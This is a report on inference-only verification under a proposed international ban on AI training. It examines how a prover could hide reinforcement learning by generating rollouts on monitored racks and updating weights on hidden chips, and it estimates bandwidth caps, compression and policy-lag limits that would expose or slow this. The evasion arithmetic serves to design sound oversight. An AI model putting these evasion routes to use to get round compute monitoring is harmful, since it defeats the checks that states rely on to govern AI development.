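# Verifying AI inference to detect covert reinforcement learning

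## Why a ban on training has to check inference

Inference-only verification is a proposed set of checks on data centers to establish that their AI chips are used only to run finished, approved AI models. States would need such checks if they agreed to stop training new models while people went on using the existing ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out such a deal, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large-scale training and dangerous AI research but preserve access to current applications.

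If a training ban lets people keep using AI applications, data centers must keep running, and the chips that run models for customers can also train them. Reinforcement learning, one kind of training, makes the ban much harder to verify because most of its computation goes to running a model, which the agreement allows.

### Pretraining, inference and reinforcement learning

A large language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that applies them to text. Pretraining gives the weights their first useful values. Thousands of chips process trillions of words, predicting each next token (a word or a piece of one) and adjusting the weights to make the correct token more likely. At each step, each group of chips computes a gradient, which lists the direction and size of a helpful change to each weight, and the groups average their gradients before the next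 step. An uncompressed gradient is about as large as the model itself, and the groups exchange gradients throughout the run.

Inference does not change a model's weights. The model receives a request as text and generates a reply one token at a time, so copies on different racks (cabinets of tightly connected chips) need to exchange little data. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* (Clymer, 2026), the fast cables between racks carry about 400 gigabytes a second, while text flows into a rack that serves customers at roughly 20 kilobytes a second. A verifier who could see only the volume of traffic between racks would have a fair chance of telling ordinary pretraining from inference.

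Reinforcement learning usually starts from a pretrained model. The model attempts tasks whose results a grader can score, such as math problems with known answers or programs that must pass certain tests. Training then makes the behavior in the successful attempts more likely. Each attempt is called a rollout, and each version of the weights saved during training is called a checkpoint.

### One reinforcement-learning cycle

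Suppose the model takes up 100 gigabytes, as Clymer assumes for a model near the frontier, and a typical rollout is 25,000 tokens long. At about four bytes of text per token, one rollout takes up about 100 kilobytes, a millionth of the model's size.

1. Load the current checkpoint. About 100 gigabytes move from storage, or from the chips that do the training, into the memory of every rack that will generate rollouts. A customer service also loads a model this way, but then keeps the same weights until the operator installs a new version.

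2. Generate rollouts. Task descriptions go in as text and attempts come out as text. If the task calls for an agent, the model issues commands to a software environment (open this file, run that test) and the results return as further input. The model usually makes several attempts at each task. Nothing the size of a model crosses the rack's boundary during this step.

3. Score them. The rollouts go to a grader, which may be a test suite on ordinary processors, an answer key, or a second model acting as judge. A score comes back for each rollout. Where the grader is a model, scoring is inference too.

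4. Compute an update. The rollouts and their scores go to the training chips, often with the probability that the generating model gave to each token. These chips work out how every weight should change. If the work spans several racks, they exchange gradients as in pretraining.

5. Send the new weights back. The updated checkpoint, or a compressed record of what changed, travels from the training chips to the generating racks and replaces the old one. Clymer says that this now happens every few minutes, and that a delay of a few hours would probably do little harm.

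The arithmetic of the fourth step explains why a developer can train with few chips. In a simplified version of a common method, the developer compares attempts at the same task and gives each rollout an advantage equal to its score minus the group's average. Say the model makes eight attempts, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and two pass. The average is 0.25, so each passing rollout has an advantage of +0.75 and each failing one −0.25. The update raises the probability of the passing rollouts and lowers that of the others, in proportion to their advantages. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Clymer cites several papers as evidence that most rollouts carry little information, and concludes that a developer who trained on only the best 5 percent would still make progress at a similar rate.

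From outside, the generating step of reinforcement learning looks much like ordinary inference. A coding agent reads files, runs tests and writes a patch whether it is working for a paying customer or being trained. Both uses run the same kind of calculation on the same kind of chip, with much the same pattern of traffic. The text may not distinguish them either, since a training task can read like a customer's request. The differences are which weights are in the rack's memory and where the transcript goes afterwards.

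A prover could generate rollouts on the chips that the verifier monitors and compute the weight updates on hidden chips. The monitored chips would then do most of the computation for training a new model without ever running a training step.

Clymer imagines a developer with 95 percent of its chips under monitoring and 5 percent in secret data centers. He spent around a week on the question and calls his essay unpolished, so the split is best taken as a rough picture, and how much hidden compute to expect needs a separate estimate. The structure of the problem does not depend on the exact numbers. A coarse statistic, such as the share of a country's computation that goes to training, would miss this arrangement almost entirely, because the monitored sites would report a training share of zero. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* makes the general point that such aggregate measures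 are not sufficient against covert development.

The arrangement is vulnerable because new weights must repeatedly enter the monitored racks and rollouts must repeatedly leave them, and both flows cross a boundary where someone can measure them. Most of the technical proposals are designed to make one of these flows slow or conspicuous. The rest are designed to leave the monitored chips no spare capacity for generating rollouts.

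### The parties, and how far one of them will go

Work on verification borrows the terms "prover" and "verifier" from cryptography. The prover is the developer or state that operates the chips and claims to follow the rule, and the verifier checks that claim. In an agreement between rival states, each would be the prover for its own data centers and the verifier for the other's, and neither would want to rely on equipment the other had built. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* therefore requires its scheme to work without either party trusting the other's hardware.

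To be testable, the prover's claim has to name a declared model, meaning a particular set of weights and the inference code that runs them. Under an inference-only agreement, the declared model would also have to be on an approved list. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* includes this check among the intended uses of its evidence. A checkpoint one update away from the approved model counts as a different model, even if its answers are nearly identical, because enough of these small updates add up to a training run.

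How hard the verifier's job is depends on what kind of cheat it expects. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* uses the cryptographers' term "covert adversary", for a party that is willing to cheat but only where detection is unlikely. Such a prover would not throw the inspectors out. It would look for gaps in what they can see. In the simplest model cheating pays only if

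gain > probability of detection × cost of being caught,

and this is good news for the verifier, who can check a random sample of the prover's activity and still deter cheating, provided that the sample makes detection likely enough and that getting caught is expensive.

Deterrence can fail on either side of the inequality. If a state believed that secret training would give it a decisive military lead, the gain might exceed any penalty its rivals could credibly threaten, and only a very high chance of detection would deter it. False alarms also weaken the penalty. If honest data centers set off alarms every week, a prover caught cheating can blame a fault and face a lighter penalty. A verifier therefore wants checks with few false alarms and few misses, but a tolerance loose enough to excuse honest errors also lets some cheating go undetected.

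### Three separate questions

It is easy to run together three things that the verifier needs to find out:

- Does it know about all the chips?
- Did the declared model produce the outputs that the prover says it produced?
- Did the monitored chips run anything else?

The division follows *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that splits verification into subgoals. One is to check whether declared models and outputs were produced as claimed, another whether the prover has accounted for all use of the known data centers, and another whether anyone has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. The paper also includes a subgoal about whether declared models have the required properties. Under an inference-only rule, the approved list covers much of this, though it leaves open what people may use an approved model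 for. The paper considers only large-scale use, meaning thousands of chips over several months.

Answering one of these questions well does little to answer the others. Suppose a rack spends half its capacity serving real customers with the approved model. Every customer reply that the verifier checks will be genuine, but the other half of the rack could still be generating rollouts if their text could leave unnoticed. Even a verifier that could account for everything that happens in every monitored rack would know nothing about a warehouse it had never found. The questions also require different methods. Verifiers can use chip sales records and intelligence work to find hidden sites, repeat a sample of recorded requests to check outputs, and measure compute and memory to detect spare capacity.

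Hidden chips are most useful to someone evading the ban when monitored chips can do most of the work. If a verifier prevents this, the hidden chips have to do the training alone, and their number limits how fast it can go. The practical reason for checking inference so closely is that the checks can limit how much training a hidden data center does, even though they cannot find it.

### Where the idea came from

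Early work on compute verification focused on large training runs. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, that developers keep records that could prove how those weights were produced, and that governments track chips through the supply chain so that inspectors know where to look. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten methods for detecting unauthorized training (for instance, runs above a set amount of computation) and unauthorized data centers. A rule about the size of a training run suits pretraining, but it suits reinforcement learning less well when most of the computation happens outside the training run, as inference that looks like serving customers.

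Researchers then turned from the chips to the cables between them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) builds on this work and traces it through three earlier reports. Scher and Thiergart (2024) explored how networking equipment outside the chips could enforce bandwidth limits that only some workloads fit within. Baker and colleagues described a layer of network taps, devices that copy or fingerprint the traffic in a cable. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, proposed "digital perimeters", which commit to a whole cluster's traffic by fixing a record of it that nobody can alter later. This approach is attractive partly because some versions could be fitted to chips already in service, without relying on security features designed by a rival state's supplier.

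The 2025 reports differ in tone. Harack and colleagues, who say they made pessimistic technical and political assumptions, conclude that verifying rules on data centers appears possible within a few years if states make a serious effort. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified, but they warn that a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until much more research has been done. They note that whistleblower programs and staff interviews could start sooner. The two positions are compatible, and both treat the hardware as something engineers still have to build and install.

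### The setting in 2026

Two publications in July 2026 brought the subject closer to policy. In the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", employees of AI companies called on governments to pace frontier development. Fist, Khan and colleagues responded for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They were unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, but made verification technology one of their seven areas for action, arguing that rivals who distrust each other cannot make agreements without it. The institute's full report also recommended that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. This recommendation is not evidence that either government has taken up the idea.

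The other was *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, outlines the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two states take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace an estimated 98.5 percent of the existing ones, and move them all into licensed data centers that each side may audit. According to *Executive summary*, an unofficial digest, the world would then pause all new training runs, "probably via something like inference-only verification".

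The pause is only an opening stage. Training would resume after long negotiations, and frontier companies would publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models, but not to the weights. Alexander describes regulated data centers and a ceiling on capabilities that both countries would raise together. Plan A advises against staying in the first stage because it expects any such treaty to break down eventually, and because a longer pause gives a hidden project more time. Inference-only verification therefore only has to work during the negotiations, but it has to be ready when they start.

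The main doubt is whether the verification tools are ready. Alexander, who has recommended grants to organizations working on the technology, puts it one to two years away. Clymer first called it an open question whether anyone could install adequate checks quickly, then added a note saying that he now thinks it feasible and expects some prototypes within months. By August, *Time* had published Perrigo's (2026) *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, which reported on a small group of engineers building the tools. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a December survey, David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims expertise, still judged the tools unready to deploy. He thought a treaty signed then would probably have meant shutting down data centers and relying on inspectors and satellites, then using verification tools to allow the data centers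 to restart.

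## Estimating what covert reinforcement learning would need

How strict a check has to be depends on what it has to stop. A prover who splits reinforcement learning between monitored and hidden chips needs spare generating capacity on the monitored racks, a way to load new weights onto them, and a way to get useful rollouts out. Engineers trying to make ordinary training cheaper have measured several of these requirements, and a verifier can use their results.

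A hypothetical data center, called the example site, makes the numbers easier to compare. It has 1,000 racks, each equivalent to about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common unit for counting AI compute. Its declared model has a trillion parameters (individual weights) stored at one byte each, so one copy takes up 1 terabyte (TB).

### Hidden compute and the slowdown target

Clymer's 5 percent figure for secret data centers is a share of one developer's or one country's chips. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* he bases this judgment on an analogy with intelligence agencies' past counts of covert assets such as tanks and warheads, which had a median error of about 15 percent. He expects chips to be easier to count than missiles, but thinks it would still be hard to know whether China had diverted 5 percent of its compute to secret sites.

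The AI Futures Project is more hopeful. It considers a Chinese diversion effort that starts a year before the Plan A deal, and assumes that both the diversion and the American countermeasures are run competently. It estimates with 80 percent confidence that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The tracing figure in *Introducing Plan A*, 98.5 percent of existing chips, would leave 1.5 percent untraced, which is close to the top of that range.

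The two estimates are closer than they look, because one is a share of a single party's chips and the other is a share of the world's. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* that Google holds the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total, which puts that total at around 20 million. Epoch AI separately estimates that China had about 2 million at the end of 2025, so 5 percent of China's chips would be 100,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.5 percent of the world's. This is well inside the AI Futures interval, which is equivalent to 200 to 2,800 racks.

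Chip smuggling offers a rough empirical check. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 despite American export controls, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 percent of the world's compute, twice the top of the AI Futures range. Much of the estimate depends on a guess about how much smuggling goes undetected. Indictments and press reports allege nearly 300,000 missing or diverted H100-equivalents. Most of these have not yet been proven in court, and two alleged schemes account for almost nine-tenths of them.

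Many smuggled chips may be running in large Chinese data centers that inspectors would find on a first visit, so they are not necessarily hidden. A treaty would also bring tracing efforts that export controls never had. Still, given the estimate, it seems a verifier would have to work to achieve 0.1 percent.

The size of the hidden share determines how much the checks on monitored chips can achieve. Let h be the hidden share of all compute, and suppose the checks slow any training that uses monitored chips by a factor s. If contributions simply add up, covert training runs at this fraction of unrestricted speed:

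h + (1 − h)/s

With h at 0.1 percent and s at 1,000, the two terms are almost equal, and training overall is about 500 times slower. Even perfect checks could not push the slowdown past 1,000, because they would not affect the hidden chips. A hidden share of 0.1 percent therefore implies a target of about 1,000-fold for the checks. Beyond that, hidden chips do most of the training, and tighter checks can at most halve its speed.

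| Slowdown on monitored chips | Overall slowdown, 5% hidden | 1.4% hidden | 0.1% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| 100-fold | 17 | 42 | 91 |
| 1,000-fold | 20 | 67 | 500 |
| No limit | 20 | 71 | 1,000 |

If 5 percent of compute is hidden, checks that slow monitored training 100-fold already achieve most of the slowdown that such checks can achieve. The verifier would then do better to spend any additional money on finding hidden chips.

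The 1,000-fold figure is less reassuring than it sounds, partly because it is relative to a stock of chips that keeps growing. In the AI Futures scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. A thousandth of that is 200,000, or 1 percent of all AI compute at the end of 2025. Training gains also tend to come early. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026), a paper on more efficient reinforcement learning, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on math problems and found that the first pass through the data improved the model about as much as the next six combined. If frontier runs behaved the same way, a covert run slowed sevenfold would have about half its gains by the time an unrestricted run finished.

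### How much of the work is generation

Rollouts usually take more than half the time in reinforcement learning, and their share rises as the model's answers get longer. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that with answers capped at 16,000 tokens, rollouts took 91 percent of the processing time for a math model and 84 percent for a coding model. With a cap of 32,000 tokens or more, the share passed 95 percent.

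Rollouts take a smaller share of training time when answers are shorter. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements of roughly 70, 85 and more than 90 percent. In the paper's own timings, which used traces from a production service, rollouts took 49 percent of the average step, or 58 percent in a variant with longer reasoning. The shares are similar for small models. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* found a share of at least half for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and *SRT* (2026) found an average of 65 percent across four training algorithms on a model of that size.

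In several measurements, rollouts take around 70 to 80 percent of training time. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) gives that range for typical training tasks. *RollPacker* (2025) reports that, on a task in which a language model judges the answers, 71 percent of the time went to rollouts, 7 percent to scoring and 22 percent to the update. Monitored racks could also do the scoring, which would bring their share of such a run to 78 percent. *SortedRL* (2026) puts rollouts at 70 percent with a 16,000-token cap, and predicts that the share will grow as models train on longer tasks with many steps. For a covert run meant to improve frontier agents, the share would probably be toward the upper end of the range.

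Most of these papers propose ways to speed up rollouts, so their authors have a reason to pick settings where rollouts are slow. The papers also measure time, which can include time when chips are idle. In the simplest design, no update begins until the longest rollout in the batch has finished, so chips that finish early have to wait. In one trace from a 32-billion-parameter model, *Fast LLM Post-training* found that chips spent about half their total time waiting for the slowest worker.

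The correction for idle time can be large. Suppose a run spends 75 percent of its time on rollouts, but its chips are idle for 50 percent of the run, all during rollouts. Generation then keeps the chips busy for only 25 percent of the run, the same as the remaining phases. A prover who filled the idle time would need only about as much capacity for generation as for everything else. A cautious verifier should therefore consider any share for generation from 50 to 90 percent.

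If generating rollouts takes 90 percent of the capacity used for reinforcement learning and training takes the rest, one hidden rack can train on rollouts as fast as nine monitored racks generate them. If generation takes 50 percent, one hidden rack can handle the rollouts from only one monitored rack. Both figures assume that the hidden rack trains on every rollout it receives.

### Which rollouts have to leave

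A trainer does not have to train on every attempt a model makes. *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (Xu, Savani and colleagues, 2025) had a model make n attempts at each problem, scored them all, and trained on only m of them. It chose the m attempts whose scores varied most, which are always a mix of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring attempts. With pass-or-fail scores and enough of each, this rule keeps equal numbers of passes and failures. If two attempts out of eight pass and the trainer keeps four, it keeps both passes and two of the six failures.

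They tried this in six setups, using models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on grade-school math, harder math and multiple-choice chemistry. In each setup they kept one rollout in four for the update, and training reached the ordinary method's best accuracy at least 1.7 times faster in elapsed time. Generating many rollouts at once takes little extra time, while the update needs a lot of memory and communication between chips, so shrinking the update saves more time than the extra rollouts add.

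The test of how high the ratio can go was much narrower, using only a model with 3 billion parameters learning grade-school math on a single chip. Accuracy held up well until the trainer kept about 4 rollouts out of 64, or one in 16. Xu and colleagues recommend keeping between one in two and one in four, and call one in 16 viable when resources are tight. Clymer reads the same graph as showing that performance has started to fall at one in 16. On either reading, the experiment supports ratios up to about 16 but offers little support for higher ones.

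This experiment was very different from a frontier run. Prompt and answer together could not exceed 1,024 tokens, whereas an agent's rollout might be 25,000 tokens long, and a grader could check every answer automatically. On very hard tasks, where perhaps one attempt in a hundred succeeds, a prover might be able to discard far more of the failures. On tasks with richer scores, each rollout might carry more information, so discarding one would lose more. Xu and colleagues limit their claims to tasks with checkable answers and to one training method.

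The experiment also qualifies Clymer's suggestion that a developer could train on only the best 5 percent of rollouts. That fraction is slightly beyond the range tested. When Xu and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring attempts, training went worse than under their own rule, because the model no longer learned from its failures. A prover would therefore want to extract some failed attempts as well as successful ones.

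Monitored racks are more useful to a prover with few hidden chips if the prover discards some of the rollouts they generate. If the computation for an update is proportional to the number of rollouts kept, a hidden rack that keeps one rollout in four can use four times as many monitored racks as one that keeps them all. The table gives the number of monitored racks that one hidden rack can use.

| Share of an ordinary run spent on rollouts | Every rollout kept | One in 4 kept | One in 16 kept |
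|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 9 | 37 |
| 90% | 9 | 36 | 144 |

Each monitored rack does work that the hidden rack would otherwise have to do. In the most favorable case for the prover, one hidden rack and 144 monitored racks train as fast as 145 hidden racks would. A single hidden rack is about 0.1 percent of the example site, but with this much help it could train at about 14 percent of the whole site's speed. If 5 percent of the racks were hidden, or about 50, the prover could use every monitored rack at the site by keeping one rollout in four, provided that generation took at least about 85 percent of an ordinary run.

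These are upper limits, which assume the verifier does nothing to stop the monitored racks from generating covert rollouts. Even a small amount of spare capacity matters, however. If only ten monitored racks at the example site could generate rollouts unnoticed, covert training with one hidden rack could run up to 11 times as fast as it would on that rack alone.

The rollouts themselves take up little room. Clymer expects less text to leave a rack than the 20 kilobytes a second that enter it. Even if a covert rack generated text at that full rate, it would produce only 1.7 gigabytes a day, or about 17,000 rollouts of 100 kilobytes each. If the prover kept one in 16, about 110 megabytes a day would have to leave the rack, an average of 1.25 kilobytes a second before compression.

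Rollouts may not need to carry much besides text. Sending token probabilities would add a number for every few characters, but *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern et al., 2025) describes a training system that recalculates them on the training machines. A verifier therefore cannot count on extra data to make the outgoing traffic stand out. A data rate limit loose enough for customer service would let all the rollouts through, so the verifier has to examine the text itself to stop them.

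### How large an update is

New weights are much larger, at 1 TB for a full checkpoint at the example site. The prover can reduce the amount of data it sends by sending only a compressed description of what changed.

Engineers already train small add-ons, called low-rank adapters, in place of the full model. For a square block of weights with d rows and d columns, an adapter leaves the d² weights fixed and adds the product of two thin blocks, one with k columns and the other with k rows. The two thin blocks hold 2dk numbers, so the adapter is 2k/d times the size of the original block. If d is 8,192 and k, the rank, is 64, the adapter is 1.6 percent as large as the block it modifies. If all the weights at the example site were in blocks of this shape, the adapters would take up 16 gigabytes at rank 64 and about 3 gigabytes at rank 12.

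Xu and colleagues used rank-64 adapters in four of their six setups, which shows that reinforcement learning with such adapters can work on models with 3 billion parameters. They did not vary the rank, and the tasks were the same short problems as before, so their results do not show what rank a model with a trillion parameters would need to learn difficult agent tasks.

Another way to save space is to send only the weights that changed noticeably, each with its position. If one weight in a hundred changed at the example site, the list would have ten billion entries. At six bytes per entry (one for the value and five for the position), it would take up 60 gigabytes. A more compact encoding would reduce this, and so would an update that changed fewer weights.

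Clymer estimates that developers can compress gradients about 100-fold with little loss, which would reduce them to 10 gigabytes at the example site. His figure of 3 gigabytes comes from a different technique, which splits a 100-gigabyte model into 32 independent experts and puts one on each server. Splitting a 1-terabyte model the same way would give pieces of 31 gigabytes. A 3-gigabyte update at the example site, 0.3 percent of the model, is therefore a more demanding assumption than it was in his case, though adapters make it plausible.

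In principle, an update could be smaller still. Clymer points out that a gradient contains no more information than the data that produced it. An update computed from a thousand rollouts of 100 kilobytes each therefore need not take up more than 100 megabytes, if the receiver already has the old weights and the training program. But a rack that received the rollouts instead of the update would have to repeat the training calculation to recover the new weights, and Clymer says that gradients cannot currently be compressed this much. The next table includes a 100-megabyte row as a stress test for the verifier.

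| Data sent to one rack | At 100 KB/s | At 1 MB/s | At 10 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB (full checkpoint) | 116 days | 11.6 days | 28 hours |
| 3 GB (compressed update) | 8.3 hours | 50 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 100 MB (stress test) | 17 minutes | 1.7 minutes | 10 seconds |

The times assume that the limit applies to each rack separately, so adding racks does not shorten the wait for any one of them. They also assume that the prover uses the whole allowance for weights, so racks that have to serve customers as well would take longer.

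Limits of 100 kilobytes a second and 1 megabyte a second both rule out sending full checkpoints, but they allow smaller updates. In 30 days, a rack could receive about 86 updates of 3 gigabytes each at 100 kilobytes a second, 860 at 1 megabyte a second and 8,600 at 10 megabytes a second.

### How old the generating model may be

Slow uploads would not necessarily stop a covert run, because rollouts from an old checkpoint lose their training value gradually. While new weights are uploading, the rack can keep generating with its current ones, so the trainer receives rollouts from a model that is some number of updates behind. Engineers call this number the policy lag.

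Lag makes rollouts less useful in common training methods. For each token, the trainer divides the probability under the current model by the probability under the model that generated it. If a token had a probability of 20 percent when the rollout was made and has 26 percent now, the ratio is 1.3. To keep one batch from changing the model too much, the trainer ignores changes outside a band around 1, such as 0.8 to 1.2. A successful rollout would therefore not raise this token's probability any further. As the lag grows, more tokens fall outside the band, and the model learns less from each rollout.

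Crude compression has a similar effect because it makes the generating model an imperfect copy of the one being trained. Gholipour and colleagues note that even with identical weights, the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them can assign different probabilities to the same tokens, which distorts the update. A prover that compresses heavily and uploads slowly accumulates errors from both.

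INTELLECT-2 is a working example of reinforcement learning over slow connections. Jaghouar and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model using computers that outside contributors connected over the internet. The contributors' computers, some of which could be consumer-grade, generated the rollouts and supplied most of the compute. Central machines calculated the updates and sent new checkpoints through relay servers, while the contributors' computers kept generating rollouts with older weights. The trained model improved on QwQ-32B, then the leading reasoning model of its size.

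INTELLECT-2 was designed to tolerate a lag of two steps. Its relay servers kept only the last five checkpoints, and the trainers usually rejected or discarded rollouts from outdated ones. At two bytes per parameter, each checkpoint was about 64 gigabytes, which would take a week to send at 100 kilobytes a second and nearly two hours at 10 megabytes a second. INTELLECT-2 is good evidence that the generating machines can be far from the trainer and use ordinary internet connections, but it did not test connections as slow as the tightest limit in the table.

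To convert upload times into a lag in steps, the verifier needs to know how long a step takes. *SortedRL* reports that the rollouts for one training step of a leading 32-billion-parameter reasoning model take 15 to 20 minutes. At that pace, a 3-gigabyte upload takes 25 to 33 steps at 100 kilobytes a second, about three steps at 1 megabyte a second, and less than one step at 10 megabytes a second. The prover's lag clearly exceeds what INTELLECT-2 was built to handle only at the slowest rate.

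The prover could respond by taking fewer, larger steps, generating many more rollouts from each checkpoint. This removes most of the lag but allows only 86 updates a month, and beyond some batch size extra rollouts add little to each update. Clymer's view that a delay of a few hours would do little harm is still an estimate, and a verifier would learn more from testing it on a large model with realistic agent tasks than from another measurement on grade-school math.

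A bandwidth limit that disrupts today's training could have little effect on future training, even if the prover develops no way around it. As models take on longer tasks, each rollout takes longer, and developers update the generating model less often. If one step took four hours, an 8.3-hour upload would leave the generating model only about two steps behind.

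## Limiting the bandwidth between racks

These upload times assume that someone has installed a bandwidth cap. Engineers could build one from existing networking equipment, and it would not need to read the traffic it limits, so a developer could accept it without revealing weights or customers' data. The cap is a strong measure against ordinary pretraining but a much weaker one against reinforcement learning, because the verifier cannot set it below what honest inference needs, and a covert run may need no more bandwidth than that.

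### Two networks, and how to restrict them

Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* describes the two kinds of network that AI racks usually connect to. The frontend network links the racks to the outside world and carries customers' requests, the replies, diagnostics and administrators' logins. The backend network links machines inside the data center. Part of it connects the AI chips to one another and carries gradients, as well as intermediate results when a model is split across several chips. Another part connects the chips to storage, so they can load weights and data and save checkpoints.

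The basic proposal is to remove the fast network between racks and cap whatever is left:

1. Trace every cable that leaves each rack. Data centers differ, and Cankaya notes that some of Nvidia's layouts send storage and frontend traffic through the same switches, so a cable may carry more than its label suggests.

2. Unplug the cables that join chips in different racks. The connections inside each rack stay, since a large model needs many chips working closely together.

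3. Fit a limiter to the remaining link, with separate caps for incoming and outgoing data.

4. Guard the arrangement. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest random inspections, security cameras and checks on the supply of networking equipment. They also suggest a metal enclosure around each group of chips, to block radio signals from a hidden transmitter.

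5. Provide a faster, supervised route for loading approved models.

Scher and Thiergart expect all this to take less than two years to develop. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer thinks one year would be enough to both remove the cables and install limiters.

Unplugging the cables between racks would not be enough to prevent training. Clymer supposes that ordinary connections of about 100 megabytes a second might replace the cables, which carried 400 gigabytes a second. These connections would be thousands of times slower, but Scher and Thiergart estimate that developers could train a model with 405 billion parameters over links of only 13 megabytes a second by exchanging updates less often and compressing them. Preventing training would therefore depend largely on the bandwidth cap.

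### How much traffic inference needs

Clymer bases his estimate on Google, which processed 480 trillion tokens a month and had roughly 3 million H100-equivalents in late 2025. A 30-day month has about 2.6 million seconds, so Google processed 185 million tokens a second. If 30,000 racks of 100 H100-equivalents shared the work equally, each would handle about 6,200 tokens a second, or 25 kilobytes a second at four bytes per token. (The essay prints 12 billion tokens a second per rack, which is a slip, but its figure of 20 kilobytes a second fits the lower count.)

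This average assumes that all of Google's chips serve text around the clock. If only a quarter of them did, each of those racks would handle 100 kilobytes a second on average, and more at busy times.

Other estimates start from a rack's maximum speed. Scher and Thiergart used published figures for the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Sixteen chips could read about 5,000 prompt tokens a second, so 128 chips could read about 40,000. The model's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, so each token can be encoded in 17 bits, and the incoming text takes up about 85 kilobytes a second. The model writes more slowly than it reads, and the outgoing text takes up about 17 kilobytes a second.

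Newer systems are much faster. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) assumes up to 10,000 tokens a second per chip for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, which gives 1.4 megabytes a second for a rack of 72 chips. Lucid Computing, a company developing this kind of system, reaches a similar figure for a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips in its design *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*. Lucid acknowledges that an AI research tool produced its calculations, so the agreement is only weak evidence that the figure is right.

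| Basis of the estimate | Tokens a second per rack | Text traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Google's average use (Clymer) | 6,200 | 20–25 KB/s |
| Llama 3.1 reading prompts, 128 chips (Scher and Thiergart) | 40,000 | 85 KB/s |
| Large model reading prompts, 72 GB200 chips (Lucid) | 450,000 | 1.8 MB/s |
| DeepSeek-R1, 72 chips (Sarbakysh and Moskvin) | 720,000 | 1.4 MB/s |

Much of this spread comes from comparing average use with maximum speed, and older chips with newer ones. A verifier would have to settle which figure applies before negotiating a cap, and revisit the cap as chips improve, because one that leaves plenty of room for today's racks could be too low for the next generation.

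### Three possible limits

A limit of 100 kilobytes a second is about four times Google's estimated average, and Clymer considers it close to the lowest that would not interfere with current services. Scher and Thiergart arrived at almost the same number, 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) a second, by comparing the bandwidth that training and inference would need. Ordinary training of Llama 3.1 would exchange a gradient of about 810 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. They assumed that better methods would make each exchange 100 times smaller and 100 times less frequent, which would reduce the rate to 13 megabytes a second. A cap of 125 kilobytes a second would slow even this improved training about 100-fold, while leaving room for 85 kilobytes a second of prompts.

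Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a limit of 1 megabyte a second, which they chose based on the traffic in their experiment. The limit is slightly below their estimate for a rack running DeepSeek-R1 at full speed.

A cap of 10 megabytes a second would let a rack handle text at full speed with some bandwidth to spare. Lucid estimates that encryption, formatting and repeated transmissions could raise the 1.8 megabytes a second in the table to 5 or 6. Lucid's proposed cap is looser, at 125 megabytes a second, because it has to accommodate images.

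### A test on four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a small version of the mechanism and ran it on real hardware. Aaron Scher, of the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), supervised the project and had co-written the 2024 proposal, so this was a first trial by people who already favored the idea.

The researchers rented two servers, or nodes, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, which are a generation older than the H100. A single 100-gigabit-per-second Ethernet link connected the nodes. Every 15 seconds, a program on each node reported how many bytes the node had sent and received, and the researchers mostly compared five-minute averages.

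The training runs used an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and a 3.7-billion-parameter version of Mixtral, which uses only part of its network for each token. The four chips split each model's weights between them, so they had to exchange weights and gradients at every step. Traffic between the nodes averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes a second in these runs, and about 1 gigabyte a second in another comparison.

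Text inference with a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 averaged around 10 kilobytes of traffic a second, roughly 100,000 times less than training. Generating images with Stable Diffusion XL produced bursts of about 700 kilobytes a second. Generating five-second videos with Wan2.2 produced less traffic than generating images, because each clip took so long to compute.

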